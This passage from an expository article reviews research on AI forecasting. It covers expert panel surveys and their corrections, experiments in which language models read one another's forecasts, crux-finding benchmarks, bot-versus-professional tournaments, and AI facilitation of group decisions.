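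The two quantities match in the top row because the vote there is all or nothing. In the other rows panellists expect to disagree even in 2030, so the average share says little about which scenario will come first. (The panellist in the top row might also answer 0%, since that is the single most likely share.)

By 2 December the institute had changed its wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. No panellist had revised anything. Readers could find the mistake because the institute had printed the exact question in an appendix. The correction came about three weeks after publication.

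A question in the eighth wave avoids the problem by asking how likely a particular vote is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050. These answers are also easy to misread, because someone who gave both would put the chance of such a vote by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%.

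### The same people nine months later

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results on 2 June. For the first time it repeated a question from 2025, on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. On a scale that runs up to 10, credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists assigned a probability to each level, and the table shows the average expected level among those who answered both times.

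| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had asked them to persuade each other. This shows that two groups can move closer together without a debate, but the question is too different from the tournament's to show that waiting works better than debating. The gap between experts and the public widened slightly.

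Some individual answers changed by more than these small averages, in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

Because these are the same people, changed membership can't explain the shift. Changed membership could easily affect a comparison of everyone who answered each time, since the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first two waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts were still answering in the second wave. A matched comparison leaves out the experts who stopped answering.

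Comparing separate studies is even riskier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the ninth wave, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 12%. The two studies asked different people, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. On the new panel, 28% of experts had such links, compared with 14% of those invited, so the institute gives their answers less weight.

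The matched comparison also can't show why panellists changed their estimates. They may have responded to new AI systems or to other panellists' published reasons, or they may simply have reconsidered the question. The institute could learn more by showing a random half of the panel a summary of the earlier reasons before repeating a question.

News can even arrive during a wave. In the eighth, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so anyone who answered after that had information that earlier respondents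 lacked.

Experts in the ninth wave, which closed on 10 June, gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released, but it could well change the experts' answers if the Forecasting Research Institute asks again. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave, which asked new questions about AI's benefits and so provides no revised forecasts to compare.

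The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard the institute launched in September, on which a group of language models forecasts catastrophic risks almost continuously. Language models can be surveyed repeatedly without fatigue, but replacing an old model with a new one changes the group's membership, just as an expert's departure does.

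### Missed forecasts and a disputed summary

The Forecasting Research Institute has published some of the panel's errors alongside its forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed, years earlier than the experts had predicted. A reader added that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so its score exaggerates how far AI as a whole had advanced.

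The error fits a wider pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Murphy and colleagues had emphasised that their median expert expected much slower progress than those leaders. Todd's evidence suggests that this gap was a reason to doubt the experts as well as the leaders, at least about the near future.

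Publishing the rationales also lets outsiders challenge the institute's summaries. In February 2026 the institute reported that superforecasters were the group most "bullish" about AI forecasting. Their median date for AI to beat human superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench, the institute's own test, was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the word "bullish" because many of the forecasters had argued in their rationales that an early win would mean little. Their reasons were that the human score came from a single exercise on other questions, that many of the test's questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and that the institute tests so many AI systems that one might pass by luck.

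Good Judgment and the institute disagree mostly about emphasis. Good Judgment did not dispute the dates, and the institute's short post had said that people debate the milestone's significance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial reason to play down AI's progress. Its criticisms of the test are still reasonable, and anyone can check them against the full report.

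According to de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, the institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Parity here means that there was no statistically significant difference in their accuracy on the test. This suggests that the superforecasters' date of 2028, the earliest of the three, may be too late.

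## Experiments with language models that read each other's forecasts

A forecaster who has read another forecaster's argument can't answer as if they hadn't, so researchers who study people have to compare different groups or settle for a before-and-after comparison. With language models, they can rerun the same question from the start, with and without discussion, and change one feature at a time. But two hundred questions still give them only two hundred outcomes to score forecasts against, no matter how many panels of models answer them.

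### Three models, two rounds

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had three models separately forecast each of 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and forecast again. The group's forecast in each round was the median.

Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others used three copies of one model. The researchers condensed comments from Metaculus into three pieces of background for each question. They either gave every model all three pieces or gave each model a different one. The table shows log loss, which is the log score with its sign flipped, so lower is better.

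| Models | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Only different models with shared information showed a statistically significant improvement, of 0.020 or about 4%. This is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 61.8% instead of 60.6%. Schneider and Schramm did not correct for running four tests. The simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, which this result does not meet.

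A direct comparison gives slightly better evidence that diversity matters. With shared information, the change for different models differs from the change for copies by 0.040. Based on the published spreads, that is about 2.5 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent.

The experiment is a weak test of whether models benefit from pooling what they know, because models forecasting alone were not significantly more accurate with all of the background information than with none. The researchers suggest that condensing the comments may have removed important nuance.

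### Talking, seeing numbers and dividing the evidence

Schneider and Schramm showed their models numbers and reasons together. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) compared a conversation with an exchange of numbers alone, using a procedure from experiments on people. Three small models from different companies estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar in each of 14 photographs. They were then told to try to agree, and chatted for up to ten rounds in messages averaging seven words. Afterwards, each gave a private answer.

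The models' first answers were typically wrong by a factor of 3.0. Averaging the three answers in each group reduced this to 2.8, and the answers that groups agreed on after talking were wrong by a factor of 2.5. (These factors are converted from the published squared errors.) Models that saw one another's numbers without talking also improved, but by less (p = 0.0014 for the difference). Groups of clones gained nothing from talking, so the extra chance to think probably doesn't explain the improvement in other groups.

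The same procedure beat simple averaging on 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup, which the models forecast before each round of matches.

Different models may help each other because they make different mistakes. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tried to create such differences among copies of one model by giving each copy a different set of documents. Their system, InfoDelphi, gives every copy the most relevant half of the documents and divides the rest among them. The copies exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but never see one another's probabilities, because seeing them might pull the estimates together, as the median did at RAND.

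InfoDelphi's Brier score was 13% better than the best rival method's on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and 18% better on 231 questions from another test. It did about equally well when the copies shared 30%, 50% or 70% of the documents, but much worse when they shared all of them. Its last step pulls forecasts towards 30%, turning an average of 70% into 50%. Li and colleagues tuned this step on the Polymarket questions, so the result from the other test is more convincing.

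A platform could try something similar by asking contributors to read different sources before they forecast. But people already know different things, so they may gain less from this than identical copies of a model do.

### Finding cruxes by comparing forecasts

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a sub-question on which a model's separate forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed their conclusions. Identifying a crux therefore requires more than one forecast.

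The researchers used 15 Metaculus questions, with about 30 forecasts each, and 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts each. A model read the forecasts two at a time and listed factual questions on which they disagreed. Another model grouped questions that meant the same thing. Separately, the researchers asked a model to predict what the forecasts would disagree about. For the basketball games, it read the scouting reports that the forecasts drew on.

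Reber and colleagues compared the predictions with the actual disagreements by pooling up to 25 cruxes from each list and counting the groups that contained both kinds. They then shuffled the labels "predicted" and "found" to see how much overlap chance would produce. This depends on the size of the groups, because with 25 cruxes of each kind, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing one of each, while a group of one can never contain both.

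| Source | Groups containing both kinds | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The overlap was lower than chance because the predicted cruxes tended to resemble one another, and so did the cruxes the researchers found. Before one game, the model predicted a disagreement over whether free throws would be decisive. One actual disagreement between the forecasts was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game, which anyone could have looked up.

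Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better than predicting them, but still missed many. Asking for more specific predictions reduced the shortfall in basketball from about 25 percentage points to 16. Some of the mismatch on Metaculus is unsurprising, because the predicting model had only the question's text, while the forecasts drew on web searches. The method counts every crux equally, whether its answer would change a forecast by one point or fifty.

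The result suggests that a model looking for why people disagree in a long human comment thread should compare what they wrote instead of guessing from the question. Checking every pair takes 36 comparisons for nine rationales and 780 for forty, but a site may not need to check them all. In the basketball data, five of the nine forecasts yielded 61% of the distinct cruxes.

Short comments would be harder to compare. If Ines writes only about licensing and Marek only about company delays, their comments don't contradict each other. A site might have to ask each of them about the other's point before it could find a crux. Nobody has yet tested whether cruxes found this way help people forecast or settle an argument.

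### Do the sub-questions move a market?

People can really disagree about a crux and still learn little about the main question from its answer. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 293 Polymarket questions. Eight models each proposed a sub-question that should resolve within a particular 30-day period. An AI system then worked out when each sub-question had resolved, and the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average price in the 24 hours after.

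They scored the change with formula D from the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, using base-2 logarithms. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, while picking a moment at random averaged 0.007. For a market at 50%, these scores correspond to moves of about 7 and 5 percentage points. Choosing the best moment in hindsight would have scored 0.129, though some of the largest price moves came from events that nobody could have foreseen.

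Small differences in wording greatly affected a question's score. For a question about whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned, one model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. Another model's question required both an arrest and charges. The arrests moved the market, and the first question scored 0.135 bits. The second scored only 0.002 bits because charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted.

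Other news can also move a price at the same time, so Dai and colleagues trust averages over many questions more than any single score. They found some evidence that the sub-questions were useful. When they told other models how Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions had resolved, those models' average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. (The researchers could not test the newest models, which might already have known the outcomes.)

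### AI forecasters against people in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as good as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 Metaculus tournament, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

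These figures compare the two teams' combined forecasts. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots eventually made the AI team worse, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found little difference in accuracy between teams of two and teams of ten, but accuracy fell as it added weaker bots beyond ten.

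The Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, has to extrapolate how superforecasters would do now, because they last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems may be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots could not have copied them.

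In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, although de Neufville considers such tournaments closer to exhibitions than strict contests.

Models may be worse at the conditional forecasts that people need for judging a crux, such as the chance of fusion power by 2035 if a regulator has licensed a plant. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

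Both people and machines are also weak at forecasting AI progress. As Alexander notes, in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but it has since solved one.

### AI help for people who are discussing a question

An AI system that gives no forecast of its own can also help people share what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 138 groups of three people, who had to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each person had some facts that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining these facts.

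The researchers randomly assigned 46 groups to have no facilitator, 46 to have one AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and 46 to have AI facilitators that wrote to each member privately. The facilitators summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The researchers didn't tell them which candidate was best.

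Without a facilitator, 15 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate, while 26 (56.5%) did with either a shared or a private facilitator. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about that candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Private facilitators did not significantly increase the number of these facts mentioned.

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from persuading one dissenter when the other two were already right. That would be useful in a hiring task with a known answer, but on a forecasting site, extra pressure to agree could remove information from the aggregate.

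There is less evidence about AI assistance with forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate. This happened even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident, and they did not establish why.

AI-written rationales have also begun to appear beside human forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the reasoning of three AI forecasting systems alongside probabilities from experts and Metaculus. Nobody randomly assigned readers to see the rationales, so the display is not an experiment. The forecasts also date from different weeks between mid-June and mid-August, so a gap between an expert's forecast and a model's may reflect news that came out between the two.

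### What a simulated panel leaves out

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also had their models rate 100 research papers. Every group of three reached agreement, and on 82 of the papers the models' later private ratings matched the agreed rating exactly. Participants in the persuasion tournament came nowhere near this level of agreement, but unlike the models, they were not instructed to seek it. The models also had no reputations or team loyalties, and none dropped out from fatigue.

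If researchers told a model to play an expert who has spent twenty years promising fusion power, its stubbornness would depend on its instructions and training, so the result wouldn't measure how stubborn such experts are. Even without role-play, models may not answer as people do. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites a study in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

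Simulations are more useful for studying how information spreads, because motives matter less to that question. If dividing documents among copies of a model reduces their shared errors, the same method is worth trying with people. The trial would have to check whether participants read the documents they were given.
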